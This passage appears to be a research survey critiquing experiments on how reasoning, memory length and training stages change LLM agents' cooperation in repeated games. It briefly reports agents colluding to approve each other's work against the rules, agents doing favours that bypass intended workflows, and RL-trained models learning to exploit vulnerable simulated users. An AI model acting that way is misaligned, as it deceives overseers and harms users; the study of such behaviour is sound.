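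These groups differ in developer and training, and the instruction-tuned models also wrote a short explanation (under 100 words) before choosing. Affonso's data include results from the same weights with thinking off and on. Affonso measures responsiveness as the cooperation rate after a partner cooperates minus the rate after a partner defects. Turning thinking on changed it from 63.4 to 64.2 percentage points in Haiku 4.5 and from 42.9 to 43.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's R1 was less responsive, at 27.9, than its non-reasoning sibling V3, at 46.0. The greater responsiveness in SODE is therefore probably due more to the particular models than to reasoning itself.

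SODE does show one way in which reasoning can lead a model to defect. Qwen3-8B sometimes calculated the value of each move for a single round. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, then

- cooperating earns 3*p* on average
- defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1

Defecting always earns more by this calculation, which leaves out how defecting affects the partner's later moves. Jung and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. Qwen's responsiveness rose from +0.53 to +0.80, and its cooperation with generous partners stayed high throughout the game. The reminder therefore made Qwen cooperate more without a change in thinking mode. Llama's responsiveness hardly changed, going from −0.12 to −0.10.

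*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of model generations, also found no general fall in cooperation. In its 20-round games with scripted partners, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and the newer reasoning model Claude 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated 42.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 54.4%. The three reasoning models averaged 91.2% with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Half the partners were of each kind, so the choice of partners largely determined the overall average.

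De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the reasoning models always did. With thinking effort set to its minimum, the reasoning models still cooperated in every round but one. This suggests that the improvement came largely from training, though the researchers did not run the low-effort test on the prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that the two generations differ in many ways and call for tests that switch thinking on and off in the same model. They also tested the two generations differently, asking the reasoning models to explain every decision but leaving such requests out of the older models' main runs because explaining can change behaviour.

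### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

Reasoning lowered cooperation in GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game with no stated goal, where two different prompts each cut cooperation by more than half. It may also have a weak effect in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, any average effect across Affonso's games is small. This evidence therefore does not support a general claim that reasoning lowers cooperation. The effects of thinking also vary by model outside games. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched thinking on and off in four models that were judging sources, and the sources' influence rose in some conditions and fell in others.

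More of the results fit a narrower hypothesis, that reasoning moves a model towards whichever choice looks most profitable given its goal and time horizon. That choice is defection in a one-shot dilemma and cooperation in the harmony game. In a long game with a generous partner, it can be either, depending on whether the model considers later rounds, as Qwen did more often after the reminder. But most of the support for this hypothesis comes from comparisons between different models.

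A direct test would take one model that cooperates by default and switch its thinking on and off in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game. The prompt would state no goal and allow only a bare answer in the visible reply. If the hypothesis is right, thinking should lower cooperation in the dilemma and raise it in the harmony game, unless the model already cooperates there every time. If reasoning makes models less cooperative regardless of the game, the rate should fall in both.

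## Shortening, editing and erasing an agent's memory

An agent's memory is easier to control than its reasoning, because researchers can delete or rewrite the history in its prompt and see whether it still cooperates. Such an experiment is an ablation, which removes or neutralises one component to find out whether the behaviour depends on it. There are several ways to do this with a game history:

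- Removal: leave out the whole history, or one kind of record, such as the partner's defections.
- Replacement: keep the history at its usual length but change its content.
- Graded ablation: show the last 2, 10 or 80 rounds and track how cooperation changes with the number.

Removing part of an agent's memory changes both its content and its length, so removal alone can't show which one affected cooperation. Suppose agents cooperate when they see two rounds of history and defect when they see 80. The longer history may contain more evidence that the partner defects. It also contains more of the agent's own moves, and a language model may simply continue the pattern. The model may also handle long prompts less reliably. A graded ablation doesn't separate these explanations either, because content and length increase together.

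Replacing part of an agent's memory can keep its length fixed, but the replacement text may affect behaviour too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which studied conversations rather than games, replaced a model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged". This removed their content and kept the sequence of turns, but it also shortened the history, so the researchers tested the effect of shortening separately. The layout also needs to stay fixed, since the same rounds can be presented as a narrative or a table, with or without summary statistics, as in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

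### Nine history lengths in four games

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, ran a large graded ablation with seven open-weight models. Each model played copies of itself in four repeated games:

- a prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim 2 to 5 points, both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant takes a further 2 points from the other (only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation)
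- a trust game, which pays 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, with different payoffs for the two players when only one defects

The agents saw the moves and payoffs of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. According to the prompt, another round would follow with 99% probability, and their goal was to maximise their total long-run payoff. They reasoned briefly in writing and then chose. Each cell had three runs of up to 500 rounds, for a total of 756 runs.

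Agents with a memory limit of two rounds and agents with a limit of 80 see the same history until the fourth round, when the two-round agents can no longer see the first round. Until then, the only difference between their conditions is a sentence in the prompt that states the limit, so the treatment sets in gradually. The table gives cooperation rates for both limits.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
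|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
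| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They classify a combination as "immune" if cooperation stays at 95% or more, and as "cursed" otherwise. This test is loose, since Mistral-7B counts as cursed in the trust game even though its cooperation fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%. Still, in 15 of the 18 combinations, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the history grew from two to 80 rounds.

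In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two visible rounds, 84.9% with three, 36.2% with five, and between 12% and 24% with ten or more. Difficulty with long prompts is an unlikely cause of the drop between three and five rounds, because each round takes up one short line and the two prompts differ by only about two lines.

Cooperation was usually highest when agents could see one to five past rounds. With no history, every model cooperated less than 15% of the time in the public goods and trust games, except Mistral-7B in the public goods game. An agent that sees no past moves cannot reward or punish anyone for them. *Coopshift*, which compares limits of two and 40 rounds, mentions a similar result for people. Ma and colleagues (2021) showed participants between zero and four earlier encounters, and cooperation peaked at an intermediate number.

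Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop. One agent defects, perhaps by chance, and its partner retaliates. With a limit of two rounds, both moves disappear from view within a few rounds, but with a limit of 80 they stay visible for 80 rounds, while each further retaliation adds to the record. This fits the split between runs in some conditions. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% in the traveller's dilemma with a standard deviation of 47 points, as would happen if the agents cooperated almost throughout one run and almost never in the other two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of an average when results vary this much.

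The sweep supports the claim that, on average, giving every player a longer history lowers cooperation in many of these games. It does not identify which part of the history is responsible, so Liu and colleagues ran several further experiments to find out.

### Filling the history with invented cooperation

To separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues kept the history in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The last column below gives the result with 78 invented rounds and two real ones.

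| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

Content matters at a fixed length, because Llama-3.3-70B went from 7% to 97% cooperation with 80 rounds in view both times. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that accumulated negative content, not length, causes the decline. However, the invented rounds promoted cooperation in their own right, so they might have raised it whatever caused the original decline. If they had only removed negative content, cooperation should have returned to about its level with two real rounds and nothing else, but it rose above that level in all five models, by 8 to 47 points.

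Invented histories of cooperation could make an agent cooperate in two ways. The agent may infer that its partner is trustworthy, or it may copy a pattern in which the cooperative option keeps appearing. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because every invented round shows both players cooperating. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses invented histories that could distinguish them, because the agent's own past move is always the same and only the partner's move varies. An agent that responds to that difference is not just repeating its own past move.

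The two conditions may also differ in how soon an agent has a full history. In an ordinary run, an agent needs 80 rounds to build one. The published description implies that agents in the edited runs were shown 80 rounds of history from early on, which would have given them a long cooperative past almost at the start. If so, prompts in the two conditions were the same length only after round 80.

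The experiment lacks a neutral filler, such as 78 lines of the usual length stating that the round's result is unavailable. Length would be enough to cause the decline if cooperation with this filler fell to the level seen with 80 real rounds, and harmless if cooperation stayed near the level seen with two.

Liu and colleagues did run a partial control in the traveller's dilemma, where the invented rounds included both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in proportions that followed the original mix. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the filler was all cooperative and 3.1% when it was mixed. Without filler, it cooperated 42.0% of the time with two real rounds and 2.7% with 80. For this model and game, lengthening the history with cooperative rounds barely changed cooperation, while lengthening it with mixed rounds lowered cooperation about as much as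 the real rounds did. This is better evidence for the content explanation than the trust game results, although it doesn't separate the effect of the partner's moves from that of the agent's own.

In the trust game, invented rounds of cooperation did not keep cooperation high when the memory held as many real rounds. With 40 of each, cooperation was back down to 10.6% for Gemma-3-12B and 11.6% for Llama-4-Scout. The real rounds were always the most recent, so their position may have mattered as well as their number. Placing the invented rounds last in some runs would separate the two effects.

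### Pairing short and long memories

When both players' memories grow together, cooperation may fall because agents respond worse to the same partner or because their partners have become worse. Liu and colleagues therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. Together with the earlier runs, this gives four cooperation rates for Gemma-3-12B in the trust game:

| | Partner sees 2 rounds | Partner sees 80 rounds |
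|---|---|---|
| Agent sees 2 rounds | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| Agent sees 80 rounds | 17.7% | 9.5% |

Giving an agent a longer memory lowered its cooperation by 33.5 points when its partner had a short memory and by 28.5 points when its partner had a long one. Giving the partner a longer memory lowered the agent's cooperation by 13.2 points when the agent's own memory was short and by 8.2 points when it was long. An agent's own memory also had a larger effect than its partner's in the other four models tested.

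However, the short-memory agent was always Player 1, and the trust game has different payoffs for its two players. Defecting on a cooperator raises a player's score from 10 points to 20 in one role but lowers it from 10 to 6 in the other. Part of the difference between the agents may therefore come from their roles. Running every pairing again with the roles swapped would remove this problem.

The public goods game has no such asymmetry, and its results are less uniform. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, it contributed more often than they did in GPT-OSS-20B (38% against 5%) and Mistral-7B (71% against 49%). In the other three models, the gap was about 5 points or less. Cooperation in groups of Llama-4-Scout agents dropped only when all three had long memories. The rate was 83% with no long-memory agents, 89% with one, 90% with two and 46% with three. This pattern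 seems at odds with Liu and colleagues' account, in which distrust spreads from long-memory agents to their partners.

### Removing the written reasoning

In another ablation, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only their action. They conclude that written reasoning amplifies the effect of memory. For each model, they report the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most at 80 rounds. The largest drop was in Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without reasoning and 6.9% with it.

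Picking the worst game for each model exaggerates the typical effect. At 80 rounds, cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, higher in four and equal in seven, and the average difference was about 10 points. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

Lower cooperation at 80 rounds is also not the same as a stronger effect of memory. Amplification is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. It equals

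(fall from 2 to 80 rounds with reasoning) − (fall from 2 to 80 rounds without reasoning).

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the traveller's dilemma, this difference is 80.9 − 11.6, or about 69 points, which is strong amplification. For Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, it is 44 points, less than half of the 93-point gap, because reasoning had already cut cooperation by 49 points when only two rounds were visible. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, it is zero, because cooperation fell by 71.5 points both with and without written reasoning.

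The GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned in both conditions. For the other models, removing the reasoning also made the output much shorter. The test lacks a control with irrelevant text as long as the reasoning, as did the test of GPT-4o's reasoning steps. Here, the control would have to be run at both history lengths.

The results without reasoning also contain an anomaly. Gemma-3-12B contributed in 79% of decisions with three visible rounds and in none at any other length. In the traveller's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 99% of the time with three rounds but less than 1% with two or five. Both three-round figures are close to the corresponding rates with reasoning, so some of those runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. This would not affect the comparison of two rounds with 80.

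### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also searched the agents' written reasoning for words about the future ("long-term", "reputation") and words about risk and the past ("betray", "pattern"). At 80 rounds, the future-related share was 0.50 in the immune combinations and 0.34 in the cursed ones. This is only an association, and it is partly circular because the future-related list includes "maintain cooperation" and "mutual benefit", which agents are more likely to write when both sides are already cooperating.

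To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers changed it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They took reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game, had another model score it and kept 1,843 passages that talked a lot about the future. They used 1,751 of these to train Mistral-7B and the rest to check the training. After fine-tuning, with 80 visible rounds, Mistral-7B's cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

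The researchers selected passages for their style and ignored the final action. But 98% of the passages that passed the style filter ended in cooperation, so Mistral learned from examples that were both forward-looking and cooperative, and either feature could explain the result. The transfer to other games rules out the possibility that Mistral had just memorised a label, because A0 was the cooperative action in the training examples but is the least cooperative claim in the traveller's dilemma. However, a general inclination to cooperate could transfer between games just as well as a habit of looking ahead.

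Mistral also became more cooperative when it had little history. In the trust game with two visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 38% to 92%. When a model cooperates nearly all the time, its cooperation can hardly vary with memory, regardless of what it has learned about using a history.

Training a second copy of Mistral on equally cooperative passages that do not mention the future would separate the effect of the forward-looking style from that of the cooperative actions. If this copy became just as cooperative, the style would not be needed to produce cooperation. Games against a partner that always defects would also help, because an agent that weighs future payoffs should stop cooperating, while one that has merely learned to cooperate would continue.

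### When agents can walk away

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) varied memory length in the Social Particle Swarm, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Closer neighbours count for more in the payoff, and both sides lose points from mutual defection, so an agent may do better by moving away. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each had a randomly drawn personality, given as five numerical trait scores, and saw between zero and three of its most recent interactions with each neighbour, depending on the condition. In a further condition, the researchers left the personalities out.

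| Past interactions shown per neighbour | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

In the swarm study, agents cooperated most when they had no memory, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' models cooperated very little without it. But "no memory" means different things in the two studies. A swarm agent without a history still sees whether each neighbour is currently cooperating, which is closer to seeing one past round than to seeing none. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing exactly what their prompts contain.

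Adding the first remembered interaction lowered cooperation by 64 points when agents had personalities and by only 13 when they did not. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with defection-prone personalities start the distrust and memory then preserves it. The result is harder to interpret because agents could move, so memory changed whom they met as well as how they treated them. Among agents with personalities, the average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5 as memory grew.

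The researchers also rated the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' stated reasons. On a scale from −1 to +1, the tone fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 when agents remembered three interactions. The decline was already visible in the first 30 steps, which they take as a sign that the model itself responds more negatively to longer histories. However, the populations may already have built up different histories by then. Showing the agents the same fixed records at every memory length would hold the events constant.

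An early version of the study also tested Gemma 3:4b, a small open-weight model from Google, and found that cooperation instead rose as memory grew. The researchers have since withdrawn those results pending further validation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides other evidence that the effect depends on the model. It measures how often agents do each other favours that may bypass the intended workflow. Showing the full history raised the rate from 71% to 87.5% in a Gemini model, lowered it slightly in a GPT model and hardly changed it in a DeepSeek model. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

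### Erasing the history in mid-game

If the record of past defections keeps agents from cooperating, erasing it might let them cooperate again. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using four models from OpenAI and Google. The agents played 20 rounds against a script that always defected. After 14 rounds, the program deleted the partner's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or the last seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control. Cooperation fell in every condition, and Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence made it fall further.

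The control does not support that conclusion. Cooperation fell by 5.4 points in the control, where the program erased nothing, by 5.1 where it deleted the defections, by 4.4 with three rounds left and by 7.0 with seven. Relative to the control, erasing therefore changed cooperation by +0.3, +1.0 and −1.7 points. Half the runs never showed the agents any history, so erasing could have no effect, yet the conditions in those runs still differed by up to 5 points, far more than the overall differences from the control.

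Much of the general decline comes from how the researchers divided the game. Agents with a history all cooperated in the opening round, before they had seen a defection, and that round is included in the "before" average of 16.8%. Without it, the average would be about 10.4%, so the opening round accounts for about 6.4 of the 7.6 points by which these agents' average fell.

The scripted partner also gave the agents no reason to cooperate again. Among agents with an untouched history, cooperation dropped from 100% to 4% after the first defection, and an agent with an erased history would meet another defection one round later. Agents left with three or seven rounds of history still saw only defections. Defecting is the best reply to such a partner, so the lack of recovery does not mean that the agents were stuck in a habit. An experiment could test for a habit by having the script start to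 cooperate, or start to copy the agent's last move, when the history is erased.

Erasure was incomplete as well. In half the runs, agents wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in their prompts after the erasure and could still describe the partner as a persistent defector. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in runs with reflections and by 2.7 in runs without them. Monoli and colleagues infer that reflections prevent recovery, but the gap was nearly as large in the control (7.8 against 2.9), where there was nothing to recover from. A better test would erase the reflections too. How much the researcher erases can change the result. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had come to approve each other's work against the rules. Wiping both agents' entire memory ended the practice in every saved history, but deleting only one part of it usually did not.

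## Comparing training stages and fine-tuned copies

Researchers can rewrite an agent's memory in its prompt and, in many models, switch extended thinking on or off. They cannot switch off safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour, in a finished model because it alters the same weights as the rest of post-training. Further fine-tuning can weaken its effects but does not recover the model that would have existed without safety training.

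Telling a model to act ruthlessly is a different treatment from changing its training. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) found that instructions in the system prompt could override a model's default cooperation. The weights did not change, so the result shows how far a trained model obeys a prompt. A model that never had safety training might behave differently from a safety-trained model told to be selfish.

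Researchers compare models that were trained differently. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and a lineage is a series of checkpoints that each continue from an earlier one.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and instruction-tuned model | Architecture and pretraining | All of post-training, often the prompt format |
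| Successive checkpoints of one lineage | Architecture, pretraining and earlier stages | All the data and methods of the added stage |
| Purpose-built copies that differ in one ingredient | Architecture, training recipe and the other data | Total amount of data, random draws during training |

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned chat models in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. The models acted as life coaches and were rewarded for pleasing simulated users, half of whom were easily persuaded and wanted encouragement in harmful habits. Two base models with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit these users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models the same size as the base models hardly exploited them. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this difference to safety training, but chat models also learn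 to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and either could contribute.

Prompt format can be another confounder. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares how well base and aligned models predict people's moves in repeated games. The base models received plain text to continue and the aligned models received a chat format, so format varied along with training. Testing a base model can still show that a tendency predates post-training, as *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports for an internal push towards cooperation.

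Researchers have the most control when they train models specifically for the comparison. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares several models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. The researchers filtered out text about AI for one model and added synthetic text (about 1% of the total) for two others. One received examples of AI behaving well, and the other received examples of AI behaving badly. Filtering reduced misaligned behaviour, and adding good examples reduced it much more. The two models with added text are the best matched, because they received the same amount of it, differing only in how the AI in it behaved. The researchers did not measure cooperation. Liu and colleagues measured it in a copy of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on forward-looking passages, but they had no matched copy for comparison.

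### Seven lineages in Coopshift

*Coopshift* (October 2026), by several of the researchers behind the experiments on history length, compares three checkpoints from each of seven open-weight lineages. "Base" is the pretrained model. "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) is the model after training on example answers. "Aligned" is a later checkpoint, after one of three further kinds of training:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better.
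- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

"Aligned" refers to a checkpoint's position in the training sequence, not a measured level of safety. DeepSeekMath's Aligned checkpoint, for example, comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. SFT can also include safety training, since the example answers for the Tülu 3 models include refusals of unsafe requests.

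Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the last two or the last forty rounds. The researchers used seven games with 84 payoff settings in all. They ran each setting five times at each history length and also collected 20 one-shot decisions per setting. The overall averages cover the six games with two actions. In the seventh, the traveller's dilemma, the outcome is the size of the claim.

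With forty visible rounds, the post-trained checkpoints cooperated less than Base on average in all six two-action games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates were about 54% for Base, 14% for SFT and 10% for Aligned. In the traveller's dilemma, however, where higher claims are more cooperative, both post-trained checkpoints made higher claims than Base.

In the main finding, increasing memory from two visible rounds to forty lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in Base, 8.1 in SFT and 10.9 in Aligned. The drop was 6.9 points larger in SFT than in Base, and the published spread across lineages implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 for that difference. The drop was only 2.8 points larger in Aligned than in SFT, with an interval that includes zero.

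Lineages differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The table gives contributions in the public goods game with forty visible rounds, averaged over payoff settings, and the change in cooperation across the six games when the visible history grew from two rounds to forty.

| Lineage | Training behind Aligned | Contributions: Base → SFT → Aligned | Change with longer history, in points: Base → SFT → Aligned |
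|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | DPO | 10% → 7% → 13% | +1.7 → −13.5 → −8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | DPO | 100% → 38% → 36% | 0.0 → −16.1 → −18.1 |
| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | DPO | 48% → 54% → 89% | +1.3 → −2.4 → −4.4 |
| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | DPO | 98% → 38% → 30% | +1.4 → −6.0 → −12.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | RLHF | 37% → 39% → 46% | −7.6 → −2.3 → −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | RLHF | 16% → 53% → 41% | −6.0 → −10.9 → −19.7 |
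| DeepSeekMath-7B | GRPO | 99% → 36% → 4% | +0.9 → −5.6 → −9.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered contributions by about 60 points in three lineages, raised them by 37 in Nemotron and changed them little in the other three. Differences between lineages account for 91% of the variation in the gap between SFT and Base in this game, and payoff settings account for the rest. The effect of the later training stage ranged from a 35-point rise in Zephyr to a 32-point fall in DeepSeekMath, which was trained on mathematics at that stage.

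The three large drops all start from a Base model that contributed almost every time, but this may not reflect a disposition to cooperate. SmolLM2's Base model cooperated in 99% to 100% of decisions in five games whatever the payoffs, yet made nearly the lowest possible claims in the traveller's dilemma. A model that always picked the first option listed could produce this pattern, depending on how the prompts order the options. Such a model ignores the history, so a longer history cannot reduce its cooperation. In these lineages, post-training may have made the model start responding to the game rather than amplified an existing response. Only the InternLM2 and Nemotron Base models cooperated much less with a longer history, and post-training reduced that loss in InternLM2 but increased it in Nemotron.

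The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. The researchers followed Nemotron through four more stages. The first, reinforcement learning on instruction following, raised average cooperation with forty visible rounds from 39% to 56%. If the researchers had used this next checkpoint as "Aligned", the lineage would have shown a rise of 10 points from SFT's 46% instead of a fall of 7. After the last stage, cooperation was back at Base's level of 54%, but it still fell more with a longer history than it did in Base (10.4 points against 6.4).

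### When a one-shot advantage disappears

Aligned checkpoints cooperated more than SFT checkpoints in some one-shot games, but mostly lost this advantage in repeated play. The gaps below are Aligned minus SFT, in percentage points.

| Game | One-shot gap | Repeated gap, forty visible rounds | Lineages in which the gap decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 | 5 of 7 |
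| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | −1.7 | −4.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 | 7 of 7 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 | 3 of 7 |
| Traveller's dilemma (claims) | +2.5 | −5.5 | 5 of 7 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 | 2 of 7 |

A one-shot decision reveals only how an agent opens. In repeated play, its long-run cooperation depends on how it responds to others. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and *q* after its partner defects. If two copies play each other, their cooperation rate settles at the value *c* that reproduces itself from one round to the next:

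*c* = *pc* + *q*(1 − *c*), so *c* = *q* / (1 − *p* + *q*).

For example, an Aligned checkpoint that opens with cooperation 80% of the time and has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 would have a long-run cooperation rate of 50%. An SFT checkpoint with the same *p* that opens with cooperation 70% of the time, but forgives a defection twice as often (*q* = 0.2), would settle at 67%. The Aligned checkpoint ends up 17 points behind despite its 10-point lead at the start, because each unforgiven defection provokes others.

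The evidence for such a reversal is strongest in the volunteer's dilemma, where the gap decreased in every lineage. In this game, one volunteer is enough to give all three players the benefit, and any further volunteers bear the cost without increasing it. Less volunteering can therefore be an improvement if someone still volunteers. In the public goods game, where contributions always help the group, the lineages differ so much that the average change of −9.4 points has a 95% interval from about −28 to +9.

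The one-shot prompts also contained no information about future rounds, while the repeated-game prompts specified a 99% chance of another round and a long-run goal. These instructions could change the gap even without any interaction.

### Giving every checkpoint the same past

In self-play, replacing the checkpoint also changes its partners and the history they create. To hold the history fixed, *Coopshift* saved records from public goods games played by SFT and Aligned checkpoints, then asked both for a new decision given the same records. It also asked for decisions with the records hidden.

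When the prompt said the game would probably continue and the records were hidden, Aligned's contribution rate was about 5 points higher than SFT's. Showing the records lowered the rate by 22.0 points in Aligned and 16.3 in SFT, leaving them nearly equal at 41.4% and 41.9%. Because both checkpoints saw the same events, this suggests that Aligned's stronger reaction to the past accounts for at least some of the change in repeated play.

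This evidence is tentative because the effects vary widely across lineages and hiding the records also shortens the prompt. When the prompt described the round as final, the order reversed, and showing the records lowered contributions more in SFT (15.7 points) than in Aligned (12.0). The interval for the difference between the two situations includes zero.

In another test, models from all three stages received the same invented histories in all seven games, with either the "final round" or the "continuing" instructions. The continuing instructions increased restraint in the common-pool resource game by 6 points in Base, 14 in SFT and 25 in Aligned. In the public goods game, they raised contributions slightly in SFT and lowered them slightly in Aligned. The effect of a training stage therefore depends on whether the instructions describe the game as ending or continuing, even when the histories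 are identical.

### Assigning the training itself

The developers of the seven lineages chose the training for their own purposes, whereas Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) assigned it themselves in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. When each agent learned to maximise only its own reward, models from several families all ended up playing greedily.

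They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called Advantage Alignment. Reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it led to a better result than comparable games did. If *A* is the agent's advantage and *B* its partner's, the new method gives the move in round *t* the credit

*A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ × (sum of *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ over earlier rounds *k*),

where *γ* is a number below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight. If the agent has done well lately, the added term reinforces moves that help its partner. If it has done badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt the partner. Agents learn to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors.

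Setting *β* to zero removes the term and leaves the rest of the training unchanged, so it isolates the term's effect much better than comparing released checkpoints does. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the term averaged 2.96 points per round, close to the 3 points for mutual cooperation. With *β* at zero, all three training runs ended at 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. But the method may not carry over to other models. When Piche and colleagues tried it on an OLMo model with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

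The main Qwen training was repeated with eight random seeds, and each trained agent was tested in 256 games. In Trust-and-Split, where two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins, the agents averaged 41.6 points against copies of themselves, with a standard deviation of 8.5 across seeds. Full cooperation earns about 50 points, and mutual greed earns 27.5. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall mean does not describe either group well.

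### One trained copy is one draw

If Piche and colleagues had trained only one agent, they would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy one, and playing more games with it would not have revealed that most runs turn out differently. The games would have measured that agent more precisely, but it would still have been a single draw from the training process. With *R* training runs and *n* games per run, the variance of the average is

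(variance between training runs) / *R* + (variance between games) / (*R* × *n*).

Adding games reduces only the second term. If the standard deviation between runs is 8.5 points, eight runs give a standard error of about 3 points, while a single run gives 8.5 however many games it includes.

Eight runs are too few to estimate precisely how often training fails, since two failures in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Agents normally trained against a buffer of earlier opponents, and only three Trust-and-Split runs tested training without it. All three succeeded, scoring around 42. But if a quarter of runs fail, three in a row will still succeed 42% of the time, so this result does not show that removing the buffer prevents failures.

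*The MultiBERTs* (2021) draws the same distinction between a particular trained model and the procedure that produced it, and provides 25 retrained copies of the language model BERT for studying the procedure. Fine-tuning results also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on harmfulness after training on the same data with different seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says a seed can have this effect by changing the order of the training examples and the starting values of some parameters.

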